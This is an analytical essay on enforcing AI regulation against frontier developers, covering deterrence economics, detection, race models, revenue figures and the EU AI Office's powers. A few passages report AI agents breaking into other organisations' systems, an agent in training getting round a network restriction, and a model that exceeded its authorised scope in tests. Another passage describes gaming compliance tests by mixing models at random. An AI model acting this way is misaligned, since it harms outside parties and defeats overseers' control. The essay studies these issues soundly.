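# Enforcing AI rules against frontier developers: penalties, staffing and commercial rewards

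## How penalties, detection and time decide whether a rule is obeyed

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best-known examples. Their models are general-purpose, so the same model can write software, summarise a contract or answer a medical question, and many other firms build products on them. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses "frontier AI" for general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Statutes need a more precise threshold, and each sets its own, based on the computing power used in training or the developer's revenue.

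Several authorities regulate these companies. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the 2024 AI Act. National data protection authorities police the use of personal data, both in training material and in the text that chatbots produce about real people. Sector regulators, such as the Financial Conduct Authority in the United Kingdom, oversee the banks and insurers that use the models. In the United States, much of the enforcement falls to consumer-protection agencies and state attorneys general, who bring cases in court.

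The mildest tool these bodies have is an information demand, which requires a company to hand over documents or explain how it complies. In an inspection or technical audit, the authority's own staff examine the model, code or records. A corrective order requires the company to change, restrict or withdraw a product. Italy's data protection authority issued one in March 2023, when it temporarily banned ChatGPT. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites this case among its examples. An authority can also fine a company after a breach, or ask a court to impose a penalty or forbid the conduct. Some regulators have even stronger tools. British financial firms need authorisation before they can trade, and their senior managers are personally accountable for breaches.

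Many authorities have only some of these tools. NTIA's *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), part of a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, cites a list by Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution of what many American agencies lacked. They could not subpoena companies' data, code and models or require companies to keep them. They also did not have the skills for a technical audit or the legal power to regulate how the systems are used.

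### The price of a breach

The standard account of when such tools change behaviour comes from the economist Gary Becker. His *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offence when its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using the same time and resources in other ways. On this view, differences in costs and benefits are enough to explain why some people offend and others don't, without assuming that offenders have a special psychology. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, state the condition for fines: a person breaks the rule if the gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The gain can simply be the money saved by leaving out a precaution, as is usually the case when a developer skips a safety test.

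Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, write the same condition from the firm's side. A firm guided by money alone complies when

k < p × (F + L)

Here k is the cost of complying, including whatever the firm loses by launching later. F is the fine, and L stands for other losses that follow when a breach becomes known, such as lost customers or a damaged reputation. The detection probability, p, is the chance that the authority finds the breach and punishes it, so a widely suspected breach that nobody can prove counts as undetected. The expected penalty is p times F.

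Suppose a safeguard would delay a developer's new model and cost it $200 million, mostly in sales lost to rivals during the delay. If the law caps the fine at $1 million and L, the reputational loss from being caught, is zero, the developer saves $199 million by breaking the rule, even if the authority is certain to catch it. To remove the financial incentive to break the rule, L would have to reach $199 million if detection were certain, and almost $2 billion if p, the chance of detection, were one in ten.

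If a $2 billion fine is paid immediately, the safeguard is the cheaper option once p exceeds 10 per cent. If the developer instead expects to pay four years later and discounts future money at 15 per cent a year, the fine is equivalent to $1.14 billion today, and the threshold rises to about 17.5 per cent.

| Fine | Years until payment | Value of the fine today | Complying is cheaper once p exceeds |
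|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0 | $1 million | never, even at 100% |
| $2 billion | 0 | $2 billion | 10% |
| $2 billion | 2 | $1.51 billion | 13.2% |
| $2 billion | 4 | $1.14 billion | 17.5% |

Delayed fines make breaking the rule more attractive, because a developer must pay for the safeguard now but would pay the fine later. A statute could remove much of this advantage by charging interest on the fine from the date of the breach.

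Small fines do little to deter large firms. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), written while the EU's General Data Protection Regulation was still a proposal, gives the example of a €1 million fine that a firm has a 1 per cent chance of paying. The expected loss is €10,000, too little to matter to a firm with billions in profit. The same text adds that deterrence depends on how likely the firm thinks it is to be fined. An authority that catches most offenders will therefore deter few of the rest if nobody notices.

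In theory, a legislature can make up for a low probability of detection (p) with a high fine (F). Polinsky and Shavell show that a fine equal to the harm divided by p makes offenders pay, on average, for the full harm they cause. For a harm of $1 billion and a p of 5 per cent, that fine is $20 billion. Large fines are also cheaper than inspectors, so in the simplest version of their model the best policy combines the highest possible fine with a low chance of detection. This approach fails when the fine cannot reach the required level, which in their model happens when the offender lacks the wealth to pay it. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it could not pay for all the harm it may cause, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the major AI developers are judgment-proof in the traditional sense. The harm from a catastrophe could still exceed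 any company's assets, but for ordinary breaches the statute's penalty cap is more likely to be what limits the fine.

Once the fine reaches its cap, an authority can still raise p, act sooner or issue a corrective order. Corrective orders deserve more attention in this calculation than they usually get, because an order that keeps a model off the market costs the developer its sales for as long as the order lasts, and a cap on fines does not limit that loss.

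In Becker's model, whether certainty or severity of punishment deters more depends on the offender's attitude to risk. If the probability of conviction rises and the punishment falls by the same percentage, offences fall if offenders like risk, rise if they dislike it and stay the same if they are indifferent. People with experience of the courts commonly held that certainty matters more, which in the model implies that offenders like risk. It is unclear which attitude AI companies have, though a firm that stakes billions on its next model does not obviously avoid risk.

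### What staff change in the sum

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the probability of detection, p, rises with the state's spending on enforcement, but each further dollar raises it by less. More staff can raise p by reading more reports, following up more complaints and testing more models. Cases also move faster when more people work on them, which shortens the wait for a penalty.

Suppose the authority imposing the $2 billion fine is thinly staffed, so that p is 10 per cent and cases take four years. The expected penalty in today's money is $114 million, and the developer gains $86 million by breaking the rule. If new staff raise p to 15 per cent, the expected penalty rises to $172 million. If they instead halve the wait, it rises to $151 million. Neither improvement is enough alone, but together they raise the expected penalty to $227 million, and the developer complies without any change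 to the law or the fine. Darapaneni and colleagues reach a similar result when they apply the inequality to India's data protection law, where the binding constraint is detection capacity, not the size of the fine. The formula does not show how many inspectors it takes to raise p by five points. The nearest evidence on that comes from experiments in other industries.

Breaches are harder to detect in AI models than in, say, emissions from a factory chimney. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons. Developers keep private what they know about their data, training and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The regulator has to prove a breach. And a regulator that can only query the model from outside judges it on a limited sample of answers, so the same model may fail on one sample and pass on the next.

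Singh and colleagues also show how a developer could game tests without improving its models. Suppose one model fails a test of accuracy but easily passes a test of fairness, and another does the reverse. A service that sends each query to one of them at random may pass both tests on average. In their scheme, providers choose whether to enter the market under licence terms tied to test results. They prove that such a scheme can screen out every non-compliant provider and keep every compliant one only if any random mixture of failing models also fails. Checklists of separate requirements typically do not meet that condition. The proof assumes, as Becker's model does, that providers respond rationally to expected gains.

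The company itself is often the best source of evidence, but it can have reason not to collect it. Reed and colleagues point out that closer self-monitoring produces the records an authority needs to establish liability, while a firm that monitors little can plausibly claim ignorance. If the knowledge comes too late to prevent the harm but in time to prove responsibility, firms will prefer not to have it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a remedy called a safe harbour, in which a company that finds its own violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it pays a reduced penalty or none, with exceptions for serious cases and bad faith. If the invented developer faces a $2 billion fine, immediate payment and a p of 10 per cent, silence costs it an expected $200 million, so once it has broken the rule it gains by confessing in return for any lower penalty. A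 penalty of $190 million would barely weaken deterrence and would spare the authority the search.

Economic models that leave out detection make fines look more effective than they are. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), audits and fines raise spending on safety but lower profits and may slow adoption. The paper lists perfect enforcement among its assumptions, which amounts to setting the probability of detection at 100 per cent.

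### The pacing problem as three delays

The pacing problem is the tendency of a technology to change faster than the law that governs it. It is easier to handle as three separate delays, because each affects a different part of a developer's decision whether to obey a rule and needs a different remedy.

The first step is writing the rule, which can take years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and the Union passed it in May 2024, with ChatGPT released in between. F is zero until a duty is in force, however much the authority knows. A late rule may also address an outdated risk, in which case firms can obey it at little cost but their compliance achieves little.

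The authority must then learn of the breach, but a developer may break a rule during training or in an internal test that no outsider sees. Slow discovery postpones any fine. It also lowers p, because evidence disappears and staff move on. Duties to report incidents address this delay directly. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, must report serious incidents. Reed and colleagues argue that one breach by an AI agent, a system that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal, gives little insight into whether it will act the same way again. The authority therefore learns less from each discovery than it would in other fields.

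Deciding the case takes even longer. The authority investigates, hears the company and issues a decision, which the company can often appeal. France's data protection authority issued a decision against Clearview AI, which had scraped more than three billion facial images, in December 2021 and fined the company in October 2022. Ten months is quick for litigation, but it can be long enough for a frontier developer to replace the model in dispute, and an order to correct a product no longer on sale achieves little. Interim orders, like the Italian one, are the main way to avoid this problem, since they take effect before the authority decides the whole case.

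### Specific rules and broad principles

How a legislature words the duty affects several of these quantities at once. Schuett and colleagues contrast a principle, that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure, with a rule that developers must evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. The rule gives developers more certainty and is easier to enforce, because an inspector can check whether the company ran the protocol. But it also goes out of date quickly and encourages box-ticking. A principle adapts to new risks and suits a regulator that does not yet know which behaviour it wants, but it costs more to enforce.

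A principle lowers p in the inequality for any given number of staff, because the authority must now prove that the company's precautions were inadequate. Legislators can write a principle sooner and need not rewrite it with each generation of models, but every case takes longer because the parties argue about what it requires.

Schuett and colleagues recommend beginning mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves. They also urge governments to build regulatory capacity urgently, and the rest of their advice depends heavily on this. They explicitly assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, but can still judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. An authority with only a handful of specialists may be unable to do either well. It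 may get more compliance from a few checkable rules, such as a duty to publish a test result or report an incident by a deadline, than from a principle it lacks the resources to litigate.

### Where the model stops

Firms also obey rules out of habit, because their staff believe in them, or because they fear for their reputation with customers and recruits. Becker allowed for motives other than punishment with a catch-all variable that includes a person's willingness to commit an illegal act. He noted that an increase in "law-abidingness", through education for example, would reduce offences even if p and the punishment stayed the same. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* relays the view that high penalties suit deliberate offenders, while information and guidance suit firms that break rules out of ignorance. Frontier developers employ many lawyers, so ignorance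 of a published duty is a weak excuse for them, though real doubt about what a vague duty requires is a better one.

The people who make a company's decisions may have different interests from the company. A manager who decides to launch may have a bonus that depends on it and may have left before the company is fined. Personal liability for managers, as in British financial regulation, gives that person a reason to comply that a corporate fine does not.

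The model also assumes that the authority enforces the duty as written. Reed and colleagues, whose work Microsoft funded, observe that regulators tend to soften duties that look absolute. Regulators publish guidance, and their enforcement policies state or imply that a firm that follows it need only correct its future conduct. They also ask firms for governance systems, which can reduce risk but never remove it, and then find it hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated failure. The duty becomes one of due diligence, which is stricter than reasonable care but some way short of full compliance. This could change the outcome for the invented developer without any change in the statute. If $30 million of documented testing satisfies the regulator, k falls from $200 million to $30 million, and a $2 billion fine payable at once is enough to make the developer comply at a detection probability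 of 1.5 per cent, though with a weaker duty than the one the legislature wrote.

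## What speed is worth to a frontier developer

The hypothetical developer lost $200 million by obeying the rule, mostly in sales that went to rivals while it waited. A real developer's loss depends on how much revenue it earns in a day and how much of that it would lose by launching later. OpenAI and Anthropic, which earn almost all their revenue from their models, usually report it as a run rate, which is current revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that took in $5 billion last month has a run rate of $60 billion, even if it took in very little in the previous eleven months. Run rate suits a launch decision, which depends on what the company earns now, but it is not audited annual revenue and leaves out costs.

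### Revenue per day

Anthropic's figures are the more reliable because it published them in the prospectus for its November 2026 share listing, where a false figure can lead to lawsuits. Its revenue run rate was $81 billion on 31 October, $10 billion higher than a month earlier, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). It booked $16.96 billion in revenue between July and September, 47 per cent more than in the previous quarter. For the first nine months of the year, ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) gives $33.2 billion, thirteen times the figure for the same months of 2025.

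OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so most of its recent figures come from unnamed people. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, did write in a blog post that its revenue run rate passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion a year earlier (Storyboard18, *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples*). In late September 2026 Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported a figure of nearly $70 billion from unnamed sources. By October the reported figure was about $50 billion, and the higher one had apparently included the gross revenue of OpenAI's partners. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a commentary hostile to the company, says Friar put the end-September run rate close to $50 billion in a November interview. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that it was still about $50 billion at the end of November,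 nearly 20 per cent below internal projections.

Dividing annual revenue by 365 gives a daily figure to compare with fines and delays. The table also shows revenue over seven weeks, which is about the median time that the best model kept its place between February 2024 and June 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

| Developer and date | Run rate | Revenue per day | Revenue over seven weeks | Origin of the figure |
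|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | $222 million | $10.9 billion | Company prospectus |
| OpenAI, end of November 2026 | $50 billion | $137 million | $6.7 billion | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI, late September 2026 (superseded) | $70 billion | $192 million | $9.4 billion | Unnamed sources |

At these rates, OpenAI earns $1 million in about ten and a half minutes and Anthropic in six and a half. A $2 billion fine would equal about fifteen days of OpenAI's revenue and nine of Anthropic's. The comparison between the two companies is less exact than it appears in the table because they may not calculate their run rates on the same basis. Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* warned of this possibility even before the $20 billion correction.

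### From revenue to the cost of a delay

A developer that postpones a launch keeps selling its existing models. It loses only the extra sales the new model would have brought, so a day's delay usually costs much less than a day's revenue.

OpenAI's autumn sales give a rough measure of that difference. They jumped after it released GPT-6 in September. Its share of business spending on the model marketplace OpenRouter, measured against Anthropic's, rose from about 20 per cent in January to nearly 60 per cent in the weeks after the launch, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Freedom Bunker. Customers were much less enthusiastic about the next model, GPT-6.2. Growth stopped, and the share fell back to the mid-30s. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* infers from the reported shortfall that OpenAI had aimed for a run rate of around $62 billion. The shortfall of $12 billion a year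 amounts to $33 million a day, or $1.6 billion over seven weeks.

That is an estimate of how much more a successful release is worth than a disappointing one. It may not apply directly to delays, because a late release is a different kind of setback, the target may have been too optimistic, and OpenAI had also been cutting prices. Still, $33 million is a better guess than $137 million for the cost of a day's delay. At that rate, the invented developer's $200 million safeguard costs as much as a delay of about six days.

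Anthropic had the opposite experience in the same months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the company's slower third quarter partly on users disliking several of its models and being impressed by OpenAI's, though he also relays claims that demand is seasonally weak in those months. Business customers evidently switch quickly to whichever model they think is best. This rewards speed only when the new model is better. GPT-6.2, for example, came soon after its predecessor but earned OpenAI little.

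It is harder to say how much of the lost revenue would have been profit. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The second-quarter profit was about 8 per cent of revenue. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) attributes $72.4 billion of the company's $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of the year to non-cash charges. Mowshowitz explains that the company had to revalue notes held by investors as its shares became more valuable, and that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent over the same period.

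Although Anthropic's margins are thin, a few weeks of weaker sales would reduce its profit by nearly the full amount of the lost sales, because it must pay for most of its computing whether or not anyone uses it. It has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, eleven times its October run rate, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that customers mostly pay by use while many infrastructure costs are fixed, so slow growth could strain the company's cash and raise the risk of default. OpenAI is in a similar position, with a computing bill that the Wall Street Journal puts at around $750 billion through the end of the decade.

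### What investors are paying for

Most of what a leading developer stands to lose is future growth rather than current sales. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion including stock options and similar claims, or more than 18 times its run rate. Investors pay such a price only if they expect the company to grow for years. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from the public and another $26 billion in a private placement. The shares closed 17 per cent higher on the first day of trading, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

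That value is sensitive to new information, as the weeks before the listing showed. In early October prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. After the company briefed them on its finances later that month, they lowered the estimate to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion. The $500 billion drop in the upper estimate is 250 times the $2 billion fine. A loss in market value should not be added to lost sales, because a share price already reflects expected future profit.

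OpenAI is still raising money. It has cut its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion and now aims to list in the first half of 2027. A developer in that position must often persuade new investors that it is not falling behind, so a safety delay just before a funding round costs it more than the same delay a year later.

Managers also have a stake in speed through their personal wealth. Anthropic's seven founders together hold about 10 per cent of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, so a 1 per cent move in the share price changes their combined wealth by about $1.5 billion. But they also keep 50.1 per cent of the votes, so they can choose to wait even if outside shareholders sell and lower the price.

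### A race in which safety costs speed

How much safety a developer gives up also depends on what its rivals do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents the standard model of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI system and the winner takes the whole prize.

Each team enters the race with a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values a disaster at 0, its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

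Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the best team leads the second by a margin d. The second team can overtake by cutting its safety to just below s − d, where s is the leader's safety. Winning in this way is worth about s − d to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. It therefore overtakes whenever s is greater than d/e. The leader anticipates this and chooses

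s = d/e, or full safety if the lead is at least as large as e.

With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. A larger lead would also allow more safety and reduce the chance of disaster.

More teams usually mean a smaller lead. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the best team leads the second by 1/3 on average with two teams and by 1/6 with five.

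Surprisingly, knowing about capabilities raises the risk of disaster. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each must choose its level of safety without knowing whether it is ahead. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning but makes winning worth less. With n teams, these effects balance at a safety level of s = 1/(n × e), again up to a maximum of 1. The chances of disaster below follow from these formulas.

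| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | Average chance if all teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Knowing every team's capability raises the risk because teams that see they are close give up almost all their safety precautions to compete. With complete enmity, though, the average risk is the same when teams know only their own capability. More teams usually means more danger, but if enmity is very low and each team knows only its own capability, an extra team can reduce the danger, because the winner is likely to be more capable and has less need to skimp on safety.

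The market of 2026 resembles the dangerous cases in this model in some respects. Leads last weeks, several companies compete, and each can use benchmarks to see roughly where the others stand. But the market offers more than one prize. A developer that loses the lead in September can regain it in November, so it has less reason to risk everything on one release.

That reassurance is weaker if AI models help to build their successors, because a short lead could then become permanent. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that this loop, usually called recursive self-improvement, is the core of the company's business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. If developers believe this, they'll act as if only one of them can win, whether or not that's true.

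### When punishment helps and when it harms

Armstrong and colleagues model a race without a regulator. *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) adds one. In the underlying race, developers meet in pairs, and each works either safely or unsafely. An unsafe developer moves v times as fast as a safe one but loses everything with probability r. Over time, developers copy whichever approach earns more.

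This simplified example sets the prize at 1 and leaves out the smaller costs. Two safe developers share the prize, so each earns ½ per unit of time. Two unsafe developers finish sooner, and each earns ½ × v × (1 − r) on average. Both therefore earn more if they are safe when r exceeds 1 − 1/v. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize, worth v × (1 − r), and its rival gets nothing. Against an equal mix of safe and unsafe opponents, an unsafe developer earns more than a safe one when r is below 1 − 1/(3v).

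If cutting corners makes a developer one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 per cent and 78 per cent. Below 33 per cent, the gains from speed outweigh the losses from accidents, so punishing every unsafe developer only slows useful work. Between the thresholds, developers choose unsafe work even though they would all earn more if they all worked safely, and punishment helps by removing the advantage of cheating. Above 78 per cent, the danger to the developer is enough to make it work safely.

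The last result is based only on the developers' own losses. If an accident also harms outsiders, punishment becomes worthwhile at a much lower risk than 33 per cent, so over-regulation is less of a worry.

A regulator seldom knows r well enough to tell which case it faces. Han and colleagues propose letting developers chowhether to enter a binding agreement to work safely. Peers or an institution would punish only developers that sign the agreement and then break it. In their model, this gives good results at every level of risk. Developers can stay out when speed does little harm, and when safety matters, the agreement assures each developer that its rival will not cheat. The punishment is essential because rivals cannot rely on a pledge that a company can revise whenever it becomes expensive.

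### The part of the harm that a developer does not pay for

Suppose a release carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that costs society $5 trillion. The expected harm is $5 billion. A developer worth $1.5 trillion could not pay for the full damage from such an accident, so it is judgment-proof despite its wealth. Its owners can lose no more than the company's value, which limits their expected loss to at most $1.5 billion. If delaying the launch would remove the risk but cost the developer $33 million a day, the owners would accept a delay of up to 45 days, while society would benefit from a delay of up to about 150 days.

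The victims would recover even less than the owners lose. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash before the listing at $131 billion, and the share sale added $107 billion. Much of the remaining market value rests on expected growth, which would vanish after a catastrophe. The company also owes suppliers hundreds of billions for computing, and they would be claiming from the same funds as the victims.

Insurance fills little of this gap. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Cristian Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover in total. He expects existing policies to exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so insurers have little reason to check how developers handle those dangers. Trout favours compulsory cover for catastrophes. He works for a company that insures AI, though it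 did not fund the research.

He also describes how commercial incentives favor preventing harm to customers over harm to others. If a coding agent deletes a customer's files, the customer can complain, demand a refund or move to a rival, so the developer has a commercial reason to prevent it. A hospital attacked using the same model may not be a customer, in which case it has no business to withdraw. It has to sue and prove what caused the damage, which can be especially difficult when many AI systems interact.

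An incident at one developer can also damage the reputations of others. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry. The careless company therefore bears only part of the reputational damage it causes, which lowers L, the loss beyond the fine in the previous section's inequality. A careful company also gains less from its own care, because it can still suffer for a rival's mistake. Even so, L can be large. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists legal liability, higher security costs, slower deployment and damaged trust among business customers as ways an incident could affect investors.

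The developer's share falls further if it expects the state to rescue it. People take less care when they expect the government to cover their losses, which insurance scholars call charity hazard. If the owners in the example expect a rescue to preserve half the company's value, they would accept a delay of only about 23 days. This expectation can matter even if the government has promised nothing. OpenAI is a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle, and its weak November figures contributed to a sell-off in which South Korea's main share index fell 5.2 per cent, as NDTV Profit reports. Officials who saw that may hesitate to impose a penalty that could make the company fail, and its managers can anticipate their hesitation.

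### Weakened pledges, pauses and a shelved model

Given only these incentives, we would expect a developer to avoid open-ended promises to stop. Anthropic had made such a promise in its safety framework, the published plan for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results. The framework committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model likewise takes only as much care over safety as its lead allows.

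Yet both companies paused some work later in the year, after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped, for two weeks, part of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

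OpenAI went further in September. After an agent in training got round a network restriction on the 20th, the company said it was pausing all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had promised to resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

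OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 by the end of November, so customers waited at most two months beyond the planned date for the shelved model. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the new safeguards justified going ahead, because OpenAI itself decided when it was confident enough.

Anthropic was no more willing to slow down alone, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry in September to control the pace of development. Mowshowitz concludes from the October prospectus that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if its competitors do too. He also thinks the company understated to investors how much it would sacrifice for safety, so the prospectus may not be the best guide to its conduct. Investors do not seem to expect much sacrifice. On 1 December EconoTimes reported that the investment firm Wedbush expected a safety letter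 by Amodei to have no material near-term effect on Anthropic's revenue or computing needs.

Fear of liability is a more plausible reason for the pauses than a legal order, since the companies announced them as their own decisions and no authority is known to have ordered one. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* mentions lawsuits over harm caused by Anthropic's models among the disclosed risks. A second break-in would also be harder to defend than the first, because the company would have known that its safeguards could fail. The August pauses covered the kinds of training and testing that carried this risk and mostly did not restrict sales of existing models.

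Concern for its reputation would have led OpenAI to much the same choice. At $33 million a day, a two-week delay costs about $460 million, or 0.03 per cent of the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in September. A company that needed the trust of investors and business customers could consider that a small price. The pauses therefore do not show that OpenAI would accept a delay of several months for safety. The change to Anthropic's framework in February suggests that at least one developer would not do so while rivals were close.

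Concern about safety is hardest to separate from other motives when the public already knows of the failure. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test, because OpenAI found the fault in its own tests and held the model back before customers could encounter it. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, since few businesses would give an agent access to their systems if it might exceed its instructions. It would have had less reason to wait if the danger had fallen only on people who weren't its customers.

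## The European AI Office: powers, fines and staff

The EU's AI Act requires developers to reduce dangers to people who are not their customers, and it has a separate set of rules for general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through the AI Office it launched in 2024, has been able to fine companies that break those rules.

Developers had a long time to prepare. The European Commission proposed the Act more than five years before it could enforce this part, and the Act began to apply in stages.

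| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| May 2024 | The Union passes it |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI begin |
| 10 July 2025 | Independent experts complete a voluntary Code of Practice |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can investigate, order changes and impose fines |
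| 2 August 2027 | Models already on sale before 2 August 2025 must comply |

The duties for general-purpose models therefore applied for a year before the Commission could punish anyone for ignoring them. The last date in the table, which EUbusiness also gives, matters less for frontier developers than for others. Frontier developers replace their best models so often that few of those on sale before August 2025 are still important.

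### What developers must do

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model is general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations (FLOP). The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, though the Commission is reviewing that threshold.

The Act requires every provider, meaning a company that supplies a model, to write technical documentation and tell the firms that build on its model what the model can and cannot do. Providers must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Those that release a model under an open licence can be exempt from some of the documentation duties, but only if the model poses no systemic risk, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). They still need the copyright policy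 and the summary.

If a model does pose systemic risk, its provider must notify the Commission and meet further duties. Under *Article 55*, as reproduced by RGPD, the provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. It must then assess and reduce the risks it finds. The European Commission says providers must also report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the dangers the Commission has in mind are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

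Breaches of some of these duties are much easier to detect than others. Anyone can see whether a company has published a training summary, so a missing one is almost certain to be noticed. Whether a company has done enough to stop its model from helping an attacker is a matter of judgement, and most of the evidence is inside the company.

The Code of Practice is meant to reduce that uncertainty. Its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, describe how a provider can show that it meets the Act's duties. Only the most advanced developers need the safety and security chapter. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign the Code.

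Signing the Code is voluntary, but it has advantages. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that the Commission, in its guidelines, promises signatories more trust and warns other companies to expect more requests for information. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Meta, which did not sign, must still obey the Act and prove its compliance in some other way.

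### From a request to a fine

The Commission's powers form a sequence that starts with a request for information, though it can skip steps. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, it can demand the documentation that a provider must keep and anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they write. The AI Office can also hold a formal "structured dialogue" with the provider before the request.

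If a developer's answers to the Commission's questions are insufficient, the Commission can test the model under Article 92 of the AI Act. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Panel members or other outside specialists can run the tests.

How much access evaluators get depends on procedural rules that the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) allows it to ask for access to source code, model weights and the computers that run the model. The Commission may ask for all the access that the company gives its own employees, and more if the evaluation needs it. It can also require the company to switch off logs that would show what the evaluators are doing. This solves much of the problem with outside testing that Singh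 and colleagues described, because evaluators with the weights can study the model directly, provided that the AI Office has people who know how.

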